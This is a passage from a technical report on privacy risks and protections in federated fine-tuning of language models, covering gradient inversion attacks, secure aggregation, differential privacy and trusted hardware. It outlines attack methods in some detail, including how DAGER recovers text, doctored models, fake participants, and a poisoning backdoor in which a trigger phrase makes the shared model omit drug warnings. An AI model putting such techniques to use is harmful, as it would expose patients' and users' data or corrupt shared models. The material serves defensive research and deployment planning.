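Zhu and colleagues published the first such attack in 2019. The attacker starts with a made-up input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the real one. This worked well for images, where a slightly adjusted pixel is still a valid pixel. Text is harder because words can't be adjusted in small steps. Later attacks added knowledge of what normal sentences look like. Du and colleagues describe one of these, FILM, as using the language patterns in the pre-trained model to recover sentences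 from federated updates. These methods worked only on short texts and small batches.

*DAGER* (2024) replaced the gradual adjustment with a test that checks whether a given token was in the batch. It relies on the way a model computes gradients. For a weight matrix that processes a batch of tokens, the gradient is

G = XᵀD

Each row of X is the vector (list of numbers) that represents one token, and D contains the error signals passed back from the output. Each column of G is therefore a mixture of the batch's token vectors.

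If the batch has 500 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers, the mixtures all lie in a 500-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional space. Under conditions that usually hold, that slice also contains the vector of every token in the batch, but almost certainly not the vector of any other token. Similarly, two arrows from the corner of a room define a flat sheet, and a third arrow pointing in a random direction will almost never lie on it.

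The attack has three steps:

1. Work out the slice from the gradient of a matrix in the model's first attention layer.
2. Test every token in the model's vocabulary, and keep those whose vectors lie in the slice. This gives the words in the batch, though for many models it doesn't give their order.
3. Build the sentences from left to right. For each possible next token, compute the vector that the sentence so far would produce at the second attention layer, and keep the token if that vector lies in the second layer's slice.

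The third step is fast for models that generate text. The vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the attacker can confirm the start of a sentence before guessing the rest.

The attack recovered the text almost perfectly. On ROUGE-1, which is like ROUGE-L but ignores word order, it scored 1.00 with the smallest GPT-2 model and batches of eight short sentences, compared with 0.09 for LAMP, one of the best earlier methods. With Llama-2 7B, it scored 0.98 to 1.00 on batches of 128 short texts, taking more than two hours per batch. It also made no mistakes in recovering a legal document cut to 512 tokens, a length closer to that of a discharge note.

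### How batch size and local training affect the attack

The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, because once the tokens fill the whole space, every word in the vocabulary passes. On the smallest GPT-2 model, whose vectors have 768 numbers, DAGER's score on sentences from film reviews fell from 0.98 for a batch of 32 to 0.03 for a batch of 64. Llama-2 7B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so DAGER recovered far more text from it. If a chart and its note together have 1,000 tokens, a batch of four would fit under that limit, but a batch of eight wouldn't. Bigger models generally have longer vectors, so attackers can recover bigger batches from them.

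Newer attacks work better on batches near the limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) narrows down the vocabulary, then builds many candidate sentences and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the real gradient. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with batches of eight film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, the attack had a ROUGE-1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for DAGER. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

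Training for several steps before sending an update gives limited protection, even though the coordinator then sees only the total change and not each gradient. In tests on GPT-2 with 16 film-review sentences, DAGER scored 0.98 after two passes through the data and 0.96 after 20. Larger training steps hindered it more. In *DAGER*'s experiments, raising the step size fivefold lowered the score after ten passes from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and Li got similar results for different numbers of passes.

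However, 16 sentences are far fewer than a hospital would use. If the smallest hospital trained on all 5,000 of its notes in each round, its update would be computed from about 5 million tokens. These tests don't show how much an attacker could recover from such an update. A phone's update is much closer to the tested conditions, since 40 messages of ten tokens each total only 400 tokens.

### Does LoRA hide the text?

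LoRA makes the DAGER attack harder because the gradient of the adapter's A matrix has only as many rows as the adapter's rank. Each row is a mixture of token vectors, and DAGER needs at least as many mixtures as tokens. A rank-16 adapter gives the attacker 16 mixtures per matrix, even if the batch has thousands of tokens. DAGER scored 0.94 to 0.95 on Llama-2 with a rank of 256, but ranks between 1 and 64 are more typical.

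*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) found that every attack it tested did worse when participants trained only a small set of added weights, and that earlier attacks recovered little from batches of more than four texts. Its own attack did better than the others and, in one example with a batch of four, recovered part of a note about a newborn in intensive care, including the words "term male infant admitted to the nicu".

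Other small adapters can leak much more. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked bottleneck adapters, which squeeze a layer's output through a narrow extra network. One of these adapters sat immediately after the table that turns tokens into vectors, so its gradients depended directly on the words. The attack reconstructed text with a ROUGE-1 score above 0.99, on batches of up to 128 texts and models of up to 7 billion parameters. This shows that a small update can still expose training data, but the result doesn't carry over to ordinary LoRA, because the paper says the attack wouldn't directly apply to other methods of training a few added weights.

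### Why a little noise isn't enough

DAGER's test fails if a participant adds a little random noise to its gradient, because the real tokens' vectors no longer lie exactly in the slice and the attack rejects them. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this yes-or-no test. Its attack starts from random vectors, moves them gradually towards the slices from the first 15 layers, and then picks the token nearest to each result. An error in one layer's slice matters less because the other slices still move the vector in roughly the right direction.

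The test used Gemma 3 4B, with texts of 16 tokens and full gradients rather than LoRA. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for different amounts of noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | DAGER, one text | TIGER, one text | DAGER, eight texts | TIGER, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.19 |

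A hospital that tested its noise only against DAGER would have concluded that the smallest amount was enough. In a separate test, noise didn't noticeably harm the model's accuracy until it exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. The hospitals could therefore add more noise than the table's levels with little loss of accuracy, at least on a similar task. But noise without clipping and privacy accounting doesn't give a DP guarantee, and Kalikman and colleagues didn't test their attack against full DP training or secure aggregation.

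Rounding the gradients to 16 bits also reduced DAGER's score to zero in these tests, while TIGER still scored 0.95. *DAGER* had reported scores above 0.99 with 16-bit Llama models, so the effect of rounding seems to depend on the set-up, and participants shouldn't count on it for protection.

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks under easy conditions. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that tests usually involve a single participant that sends the gradient of one small batch. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a gap between such demonstrations and the risk in realistic deployments, but it studied image models and leaves open whether its conclusions apply to text. The published attacks would probably recover little from a hospital that sent one rank-16 adapter after training on thousands of notes. But that is a guess about existing attacks,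 and a hospital legally barred from sharing records shouldn't rely on it. If someone could recover a patient's details from an update, the update may itself be personal data.

### A coordinator that tampers with the model

The coordinator in the cases above follows the procedure and only studies what it receives. A coordinator that sends out a doctored model can learn much more. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes a specially designed base model and LoRA matrices that turn each participant's update into a copy of that participant's text.

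The doctored model attaches a very large number to each position in the text, in a different place for each. It then passes the token vectors from layer to layer almost unchanged. As a result, each column of B's gradient consists almost entirely of the vector for one chosen position. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers reveal a 16-token text. Lowering the rank doesn't help much, because the attacker can use more layers.

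With that set-up, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from RoBERTa, an older model used mainly for classifying text. It recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens in batches of eight texts, and between 41.6% and 52.2% in batches of 64. Recovery was worse for longer texts.

A model altered this way is useless for its real task, so a hospital that tested it before training would probably notice. A phone user is less likely to notice, because phones train in the background, often overnight, and the attack needs only one round. Participants can protect themselves by downloading the open-weight base model directly from its developer and checking that the file matches the published checksum. The coordinator then can't replace the base model, though it still controls the adapter it sends each round.

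The base model can also put client data at risk, even if the coordinator plays no part in the attack. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which someone publishes a base model altered to memorise more of the data people later tune it on. This makes membership inference and extraction easier for anyone who can query the fine-tuned model.

### Limits on who can take part

Federated fine-tuning is mostly an option for open-weight models, because every participant needs the model's weights and companies that sell access to closed models don't release them. Jin and colleagues point out that many participants also lack the hardware to hold a whole model, and therefore combine federated training with split training.

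The three hospitals could probably run the training themselves, since an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one data-centre processor with room for LoRA training. But a hospital with that processor could also tune the model on its own notes without sending anything to anyone. It should compare the results of local and federated tuning before joining, because the other hospitals' notes may not improve its drafts enough to justify the risk.

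Fine-tuning is harder on phones. The same model would take up 4 gigabytes even if the keyboard maker compressed it to four bits per weight. Training needs more memory for activations and gradients, and many phones have only 8 gigabytes for everything they run. The keyboard maker would need a far smaller model, perhaps with a few hundred million weights. It would also have to leave out older phones, which could skew the results towards people who can afford new ones.

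### When participants' data differs

Averaging the clients' adapters can produce one that works poorly for every client. If one hospital treats mainly children and another mainly older heart patients, their adapters will move in different directions. Training for fewer steps between rounds limits this drift but increases network traffic.

The hospitals could also share only part of the adapter. With FedSA-LoRA, each would keep its own B matrix and could preserve its own note-writing style. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) describes IFCA, which assigns each participant to one group of similar participants and keeps a separate adapter for each group. The keyboard maker could use this to separate people who write in different languages. But with smaller groups, each average includes fewer people, so each person's messages have more influence on the result.

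### A participant can poison the result

The coordinator can't see the records, so it can't easily tell whether an update came from real records. A participant could add false examples to its data so that the shared model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. For example, the model might leave a drug warning out of any note that mentions a particular clinic. It could still look normal in tests that don't include the phrase.

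The weighted average makes this easier. The smallest hospital has only 10% of the notes, but if it multiplies its update by ten, it moves the shared adapter as far as if all three hospitals had sent its original update. It could also raise its weight from 10% to 50% by claiming to have 45,000 notes instead of 5,000.

The hospitals can agree on the weights beforehand, cap the size of each update and test the shared model after every round. These measures limit crude attacks but may miss a phrase nobody thinks to test. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* cites an earlier re-evaluation in which several poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions than their inventors had reported. That finding is more reassuring for the keyboard maker, with its thousands of phones, than for a group of three hospitals.

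### Google's keyboard models

The best-known deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In 2018, Google researchers described training a next-word model on users' phones with federated averaging. The model had only 1.4 million weights. Over 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days, 1.5 million phones trained it on 600 million sentences. A phone took part only while it was charging, idle and on an unmetered network. The finished model predicted the next word better than one Google had trained on its servers, partly because the phones had better examples of what people type.

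That version had no DP guarantee. In 2022, Google announced a Spanish-language model with a DP guarantee of ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covered everything a phone contributed, not just one message.

Google couldn't use the standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD, which assumes participants are chosen at random, because phones are available only when their owners are charging them. It instead used DP-FTRL, which adds noise that partly cancels out from one round to the next, so the sum of the updates over many rounds stays accurate. The privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how long it waits before taking part again, both of which Google can control.

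By 2023, Google had trained and launched more than 20 Gboard models this way, and all its neural next-word models for the keyboard had DP guarantees. It stated their strength as a number called ρ, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of about 4.5 for the strongest guarantee and 15.6 for the weakest. An ε of 4.5 still allows an attack to identify up to 90% of participants at a 1% false positive rate, and an ε of 15.6 sets no useful limit. Google's servers added the noise, so they received the phones' exact updates, except for two models for which Google also used secure aggregation.

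Gboard shows that a company can run federated training with differential privacy on millions of phones. It is weaker evidence that this would work for foundation models, because an 8-billion-parameter model is more than 5,000 times larger than the Gboard model Google described in 2018.

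## Secure aggregation

A coordinator needs only the sum of the participants' updates to average them, but in ordinary federated averaging it receives each update separately and can sometimes reconstruct text from it. Secure aggregation protocols reveal the sum to the coordinator without revealing any single update. If some participants should count for more, each participant multiplies its update by its weight before the protocol starts.

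### How the masks cancel

Suppose three hospitals, North, East and West, hold the numbers 5, 3 and 9 and want a coordinator to learn only the total. They calculate modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result is between 0 and 99. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number in that range, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

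| Hospital | Number | Masks | Message to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | +20 (with East), +35 (with West) | 60 |
| East | 3 | −20 (with North), +50 (with West) | 33 |
| West | 9 | −35 (with North), −50 (with East) | −76, which becomes 24 |

The coordinator adds 60, 33 and 24 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100. The result is the true total because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

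The coordinator learns nothing from North's message of 60 alone, because the random masks make every result from 0 to 99 equally likely. With ordinary addition, some messages would reveal information. For example, North's two masks could add up to at most 198, so the coordinator could infer from a message of 205 that North's number was at least 7.

A model update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers, and the participants mask each one in this way.

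### Keys, dropouts and late messages

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a protocol for phones, which can't contact each other directly and often lose their connection.

The masks are as long as the update, so sending one to every other participant would take far too much data. Instead, each participant creates a private key and a matching public key, and the coordinator passes around only the public keys, which are short. In any pair, each participant combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number, which the coordinator can't work out from the public keys. Both then use this number to seed a program that generates a long series of random-looking numbers, which serves as their shared mask.

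If West loses its connection before sending its message, the masked values the coordinator has received add up to 60 + 33 = 93, but North's and East's actual numbers add up to 8. The other 85 comes from the masks they share with West. In case this happens, each participant splits its private key into shares at the start and sends one, encrypted, to each of the others. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. North and East send the coordinator their shares of West's key, and the coordinator uses them to recompute West's masks and subtract them.

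This creates a new danger if West was merely slow. When its message of 24 arrives, the coordinator can add back the 85 and get 109, or 9 modulo 100, which is West's number. A dishonest coordinator could do the same by falsely claiming that West had dropped out.

Each participant therefore adds a second mask, generated from its own seed, and splits that seed into shares too. If West's second mask is 41, it sends 65 instead of 24, and removing the other masks leaves 50. The coordinator asks for shares of a participant's private key if that participant dropped out, or shares of the second mask's seed if its message arrived. An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for any one participant.

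The complete message from participant u is

y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(s_{u,v}) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(s_{u,v}) (mod R)

Here x_u is the update, b_u is the participant's own seed, s_{u,v} is the seed it shares with participant v, PRG is the program that expands seeds into masks, and R is the modulus (100 in the example).

The protocol takes four rounds:

1. Participants exchange public keys through the coordinator.
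2. They exchange encrypted shares of their private keys and second seeds.
3. They send their masked updates.
4. The survivors send the shares that the coordinator needs to remove the remaining masks.

A coordinator could still try to collect both kinds of share by telling some participants that West had dropped out and others that it hadn't. To prevent this, the protocol can add a round in which participants sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures. The threshold t must also be more than half the participants, or more than two thirds if up to a third might be colluding with the coordinator. With five hospitals, the stricter rule means t = 4, which allows for one dropout and one colluder, but with three hospitals it allows for neither.

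### What the protocol costs

Secure aggregation adds a moderate amount of network traffic. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that 16,384 participants, each with an update of 16.8 million 16-bit numbers, would transfer 1.98 times as much data as without protection. The hospital group's rank-16 adapter is this size, so its 34 megabytes would become about 66. Most of the increase comes from sending each number with enough bits to hold the total, because the sum of 16,384 such numbers can need 30 bits. With three hospitals, the sum needs only 18 bits, so each hospital would transfer about 38 megabytes.

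Dropouts increase the server's computing time. In a test with 1,000 participants and 100,000 numbers each, each participant's computing took less than two seconds. The server took five seconds if everyone stayed, three minutes if 10% dropped out and seven minutes if 30% did, because it had to recompute the masks each missing participant shared with every remaining one. The time grows with the length of the update, so the same program would need about 19 hours for the hospital group's adapter at 30% dropouts, though many processors could share the work.

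Organisations don't have to write the protocol themselves. Flower, an open-source framework for federated training, includes the protocol and a successor called SecAgg+, according to Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols*.

### Protocols that need one message

In SecAgg+, participants share masks with only a small random set of others, so the server's traffic grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants rather than to its square (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, *DisAgg*, 2026). But participants' phones still have to stay online for several rounds. According to Gascón and Raykova (*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, 2026), this requirement has limited the use of secure aggregation, although Google has used two generations of it on a large scale.

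Newer protocols let each participant send one message whenever it is ready. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. In the system Google announced in May 2026, phones encrypt their data so the server can add it up without decrypting it. The total can be decrypted only with information held by small committees of phones, and only after noise is added for differential privacy (DP). Google also runs the server's part inside sealed hardware. It plans to use the system to measure how well Android's safety features work, which involves much less data than tuning a language model.

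One-message protocols need other safeguards against a dishonest server. Willow relies on an extra committee to check that the server has added the messages correctly, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce that committee's work. An abstract from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) describes TACITA, a one-message protocol designed to stop the server from altering the encrypted messages.

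In DisAgg, each participant splits its update into shares instead of masking it, and sends one encrypted share to each member of a committee of participants. The members add up the shares they receive, and the server combines their results into the total. With 100,000 participants and updates of 100,000 numbers, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one-message protocol.

That speed requires committee members to download more data. With a million participants and a million numbers each, every committee member would download more than 12 gigabytes per round at the fastest setting. With a larger committee, each member downloads 269 megabytes, and the protocol is still three times as fast as the earlier one, whose committee members download about 32 megabytes. The keyboard maker would have to limit committee duty to phones on unmetered networks.

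### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation hides everything except the sum, so the protection depends on how many updates it combines. In the example, East can subtract its own 3 from 17 and learn that North and West hold 14 between them. If West tells East its number, East can work out North's too.

Secure aggregation protects clients much better when it sums gradients from many phones. If 1,000 phones each compute one gradient from 400 tokens, the sum covers 400,000 tokens, about 100 times the DAGER attack's limit for Llama-2 7B. The coordinator may still learn that someone typed an unusual word, but not who typed it.

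*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how a group of pharmaceutical companies used secure aggregation to train a shared model. A company could still discover that someone in the group had trained on a particular record, but not which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. Hiding the source helps hospitals less, because revealing that a patient's record was used may be enough to harm the patient, and a note that mentions a local clinic shows which hospital it came from.

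*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a membership test that estimates features of one participant's updates from the sums of many rounds. Hospitals are more exposed to this than phones because they take part repeatedly with mostly the same records. If a hospital skips some rounds, comparing the sums with and without it gives further clues about its updates.

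Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to detect, because the coordinator can't inspect or cap an individual update. A participant could double the values in its update without anyone noticing. Bonawitz and colleagues considered requiring a cryptographic proof that each update was within limits, but in 2017 even one proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

### A coordinator that cheats

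A coordinator can get around secure aggregation by inventing participants. If East and West in the example were fake and both sent zero, the total would be North's 5. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues used this method to isolate one participant's update, then reconstructed images and text from it with a doctored model (*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, 2023). The coordinator needs to cheat in only a few rounds, so the finished model can still work well.

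This is a realistic threat, because Google researchers once added 189 simulated devices to Gboard's training for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues also suggest that two or three employees could carry out the attack, since companies often require only that many people to approve a code change.

A trusted register of participants' keys prevents the coordinator from impersonating them. Three hospitals can easily exchange keys in person. If a keyboard maker coordinates training across its users' phones, somebody else would need to run the register, and even then the company could buy a few hundred phones and enrol them as participants.

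Secure aggregation can also fail to protect a client when all the participants are real. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed that a coordinator can send the normal model to its target and a doctored one to everybody else. The doctored model always produces a gradient of zero, so the sum is the target's gradient. The attack works with any number of participants and any secure aggregation protocol, because the protocol still adds up its inputs correctly.

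LoRA could make this attack very simple. The gradient for each of the two matrices, A and B, contains the other matrix as a factor, so if the coordinator sends all zeros for both, both gradients are zero. The participant's model would behave exactly like the base model, so nothing would look broken. The hospitals can prevent this by fixing A at values they have agreed among themselves.

The general remedy is to check that everyone has received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. Hospitals can compare checksums before each round. Phones could include the model's checksum in the seeds for their shared masks, so that the masks would cancel only between phones with identical models.

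### What the finished model remembers

When all parties follow the protocol, secure aggregation produces the same shared model as ordinary averaging, apart from small rounding errors. Anyone who can query that model, including the other participants, can still try to extract training records from it.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, measured memorisation with three simulated participants. Each held a different set of medical questions and answers mixed with real patient records. After five rounds, the team prompted the models with the beginnings of those records and checked whether they continued them correctly. Before tuning, the models reproduced less than 0.06% of the passages word for word. Full fine-tuning raised this to what the team called alarmingly high rates, especially for records that appeared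 ten times. LoRA reduced memorisation up to tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. It helped Llama 2 7B much more than a Mistral model of the same size.

### Splitting the noise among the participants

DP can limit what both the sum and the finished model reveal. If the coordinator adds the noise, the participants have to trust it to do so. In distributed DP, each participant instead clips its update to a maximum length C, adds a share of the noise and then masks the result.

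The variances of independent noise add up. If the total needs noise with standard deviation σ, each of n participants adds noise with standard deviation σ/√n, because n × (σ/√n)² = σ². With 10,000 phones, each phone's noise has a standard deviation of only 1% of σ. This is far too little to protect one phone's update, so distributed DP depends on secure aggregation to hide the update. In the fake-participant attack, only the target's own noise, at 1% of σ, still protects its update.

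Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, but updates contain fractions. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to combine the two:

1. Each participant clips its update and scales it up, so that rounding will lose little detail.
2. It applies a random rotation that spreads the update's content evenly, so that no single number is very large. The server can reverse this later.
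3. It rounds each number up or down at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 with a probability of 70%, so the errors tend to cancel out. If rounding makes the whole update too long, the participant rounds it again.
4. It adds whole-number noise and sends the result through secure aggregation.

The modulus must be large enough to hold the noisy total. With a modulus of 100, a true total of 117 would be read as 17, and an error like that could do more damage than the noise. In tests by Kairouz and colleagues, 16 bits per number were enough to nearly match the accuracy achieved when a trusted server adds the noise.

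When participants drop out, the total loses their share of the noise. If 2,000 of the 10,000 phones drop out, the total has only 89% of the planned noise. The keyboard maker can compensate by making each phone's share large enough that the smallest group it will accept still adds the planned amount. If that group is two thirds of the phones, the total will have 22% more noise than necessary when all of them stay.

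### When each participant adds all the noise

In local differential privacy (DP), each of the n participants adds noise with the full standard deviation σ, so the guarantee holds even if the coordinator isolates one update. But the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√n instead of σ, which makes the model less accurate.

The table compares the two methods for σ = 2C, where the noise has to hide a participant's whole update. It assumes two more hospitals have joined the original three.

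| Standard deviation of the noise in each number | 10,000 phones | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed DP, one participant's message | 0.02C | 0.89C |
| Distributed DP, average of all updates | 0.0002C | 0.4C |
| Local DP, one participant's message | 2C | 2C |
| Local DP, average of all updates | 0.02C | 0.89C |

For an adapter with 1 million weights, the total length of the noise is 1,000 times these figures, while the average update is at most C long. With distributed DP, the phones' average would contain noise about 0.2C long, so the model could still learn. Local DP would raise the noise to 20C. The keyboard maker has 100,000 phones, so it could run ten such rounds before any phone had to take part twice.

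For the five hospitals, the noise would have a norm of 400C with distributed DP and about 890C with local DP. Either would almost certainly drown out any useful signal. There are too few hospitals to hide one hospital's contribution among the others'.

The hospitals mainly need to protect individual patients' privacy. Each hospital holds its own patients' records, so it can run DP-SGD locally with a patient-level guarantee and send only the noisy result. The noise then has to mask one patient's contribution instead of a whole hospital's, and the guarantee holds against the coordinator and the other hospitals even if secure aggregation fails. The smallest hospital's average gradient will be the noisiest because it has the fewest patients.

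The hospitals could each add less noise and use secure aggregation to combine it, but they would gain little. With three hospitals, each would add 58% of the full amount. Any hospital could then subtract its own noise from the total, leaving only 82% of the full amount to protect the others' patients.

### Tests with language-model adapters

Secure aggregation itself seems to do little harm to accuracy. Mehmood and colleagues found that rounding had a negligible effect if the modulus was at least 2³². Bossy and colleagues combined secure aggregation with LoRA while maintaining performance. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) removes some of the adapter's weights and adds up the rest in encrypted form, which hides individual updates without masks.

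DP noise does more damage to adapters. Bossy and colleagues cite two earlier studies of federated LoRA that found noticeable performance losses even with weak privacy guarantees. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) uses the local approach, in which each participant adds noise to its adapter matrices before sending them.

*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) aims to train both matrices without amplifying the noise. Under strong DP, its method improved on earlier ones by up to 11.5% on a general-knowledge test with a 7-billion-parameter model, and by up to 46% on school mathematics problems with a 13-billion-parameter model. These are gains over other DP methods, so they don't show how much the noise still reduced accuracy.

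The choice of method matters most when the privacy guarantee is strong. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* compared its alternating method with three others on four text-classification tasks. The alternating method's lead was largest at ε = 1, and by ε = 3 the four methods performed more similarly.

*Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) used six participants, close to the number of hospitals in the example. It left out methods that only correct the error from averaging A and B separately, because earlier work had found that DP noise made them much less accurate. Computing the average correctly is therefore not enough reason to choose a method for hospitals that plan to use DP. Both comparisons used versions of RoBERTa, so they don't show how well a noisy adapter would draft discharge notes.

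## Protected hardware and encrypted computation

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator add up numbers it can't read individually, but fine-tuning takes much more than addition. A provider can train on client data it isn't meant to be able to read by running the job in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't normally look into, or by computing on numbers that stay encrypted, or split between several parties, from start to finish. TEEs are fast enough to use today, but the client has to trust the hardware. Encrypted computation requires less of that trust, but it is hundreds to tens of thousands of times slower than ordinary training.

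### A training job inside a TEE

Suppose the hospital wants to tune an open-weight model on a provider's machine without showing its notes to the provider's staff. The job has seven steps:

1. **Agree on the software.** The provider gives the hospital the source code of everything that will run inside the TEE. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, inspects the code, builds the program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
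2. **Measure it.** The provider starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual computer inside the TEE. The processor computes the hash of the software as it loads.
3. **Sign the measurement.** The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. The processor puts the hash and the public key into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed proof is called attestation.
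4. **Check the report.** The hospital checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hash with its own.
5. **Release the decryption key.** The hospital has already uploaded its notes in encrypted form. It now sends the key to them, locked with the program's public key, so that only the program in the TEE can use it.
6. **Train.** The program decrypts the notes in protected memory and trains the adapter.
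7. **Return the adapter.** The program encrypts the adapter and every checkpoint with a key that the hospital holds, and only then writes them to the provider's disk.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a similar exchange between phones and a server, lists two more checks for step 4. The phone confirms that the program started with valid settings and that the TEE itself generated the key-exchange message. Without the second check, a dishonest provider could pass on a genuine report with its own public key attached, and then decrypt the hospital's reply. The hospital should also send a random number for the processor to include in the report, which proves that the report is new.

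The processor still computes on unencrypted data. The TEE encrypts data in main memory and on the links between chips, and the operator's software never has the keys. A thief who copies the provider's disks, or a court that orders the provider to hand over stored files, would get only encrypted notes. An American hospital still needs a business associate agreement with the provider.

### How much a TEE slows training

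Most training computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the sealed environment must include them too. NVIDIA builds this protection into its Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, and fuses a private signing key into each chip at the factory, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Up to eight of these GPUs can work together over encrypted links. The older H100 also has a protected mode. A service from Intel (2026) can check the main processor and an H100 or B200 in one procedure.

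*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training times on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Model sizes are given in parameters.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
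| About 43 billion, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations took no longer. The whole slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which the hospital could avoid by tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

Protection slows a single GPU for a different reason. Each instruction from the main processor took about 16 microseconds with protection, instead of 3.5. When Asad and Grunseid used one GPU to answer queries, this and related delays cut speed by 35% to 39% with standard software, but by less than 1% with software adapted to the protected mode. They didn't test training on a single GPU, only on eight, so the hospital should time a short trial before it budgets for a long run.

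Models that need more than eight GPUs are harder to protect. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly, but the protected mode blocks this, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect.

The hospital would also need to run the finished model in a TEE if it wants to hide the charts clinicians submit from the provider. NVIDIA advertises that queries in a TEE run at up to 98% of normal speed. In NVIDIA's own tests with a large Qwen model, the TEE reduced speed by 1% to 7.5%.

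### Where a client can get one

In 2026, a client can rent the hardware more easily than it can buy a finished service. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines that combine Intel's TEE, called TDX, with H100 GPUs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* is a technical evaluation of that set-up. Microsoft has rented out similar machines, with AMD processors and one H100 each, since 2024. On either cloud, the hospital or a contractor would have to supply the training program and do the checks in step 4.

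The managed fine-tuning services described earlier receive readable text or tokens, so the hospital can't assume that its tuning jobs run on a provider's TEE machines. If a vendor advertises "confidential fine-tuning", the hospital should ask for the source code and a signed report that it can verify itself, because without them it is relying on a contractual promise.

A TEE could also allow private tuning of closed models. The developer could send its encrypted weights to the TEE and the hospital its encrypted notes, and neither would see the other's data. But the developer would have to let the hospital or an auditor inspect the training program, and the adapter would work only with the developer's model.

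The three hospitals that can't pool their records could use the same arrangement. Each would release its key only to a program that trains one shared adapter and outputs nothing else. They would need legal advice first, because putting encrypted records into a shared machine may still count as sharing them.

### Google's attested aggregation

The keyboard maker could use a TEE to combine data from its phones. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe a system that Google designed for this:

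1. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists every computation allowed to use it.
2. A program called the ledger, which runs in a TEE, controls the decryption keys. Google publishes the source code, so the phone can check the ledger's attestation before it uploads anything.
3. When Google wants to run a computation, the ledger checks that the program matches the policy and hasn't used up its permitted number of runs. It then gives the program access to the data.
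4. The program, also in a TEE, combines the data from many phones and adds noise for differential privacy (DP). Google receives only the noisy result.

Masking protocols also hide each phone's update, but a company can defeat them by adding fake participants, which leaves a real phone protected only by its own small share of the noise. In Google's design, the attested program clips each contribution and adds all the noise itself, so the differential privacy guarantee holds for a phone even if every other participant is fake.

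The ledger also prevents Google from weakening the guarantee by repeating a computation. If Google could run it many times with fresh noise, it could average the noise away. If the noise stayed the same, Google could run the computation with and without one phone and subtract the results. The ledger has to keep a record of which computations have already run, even if somebody restarts the system or restores an old copy of it.

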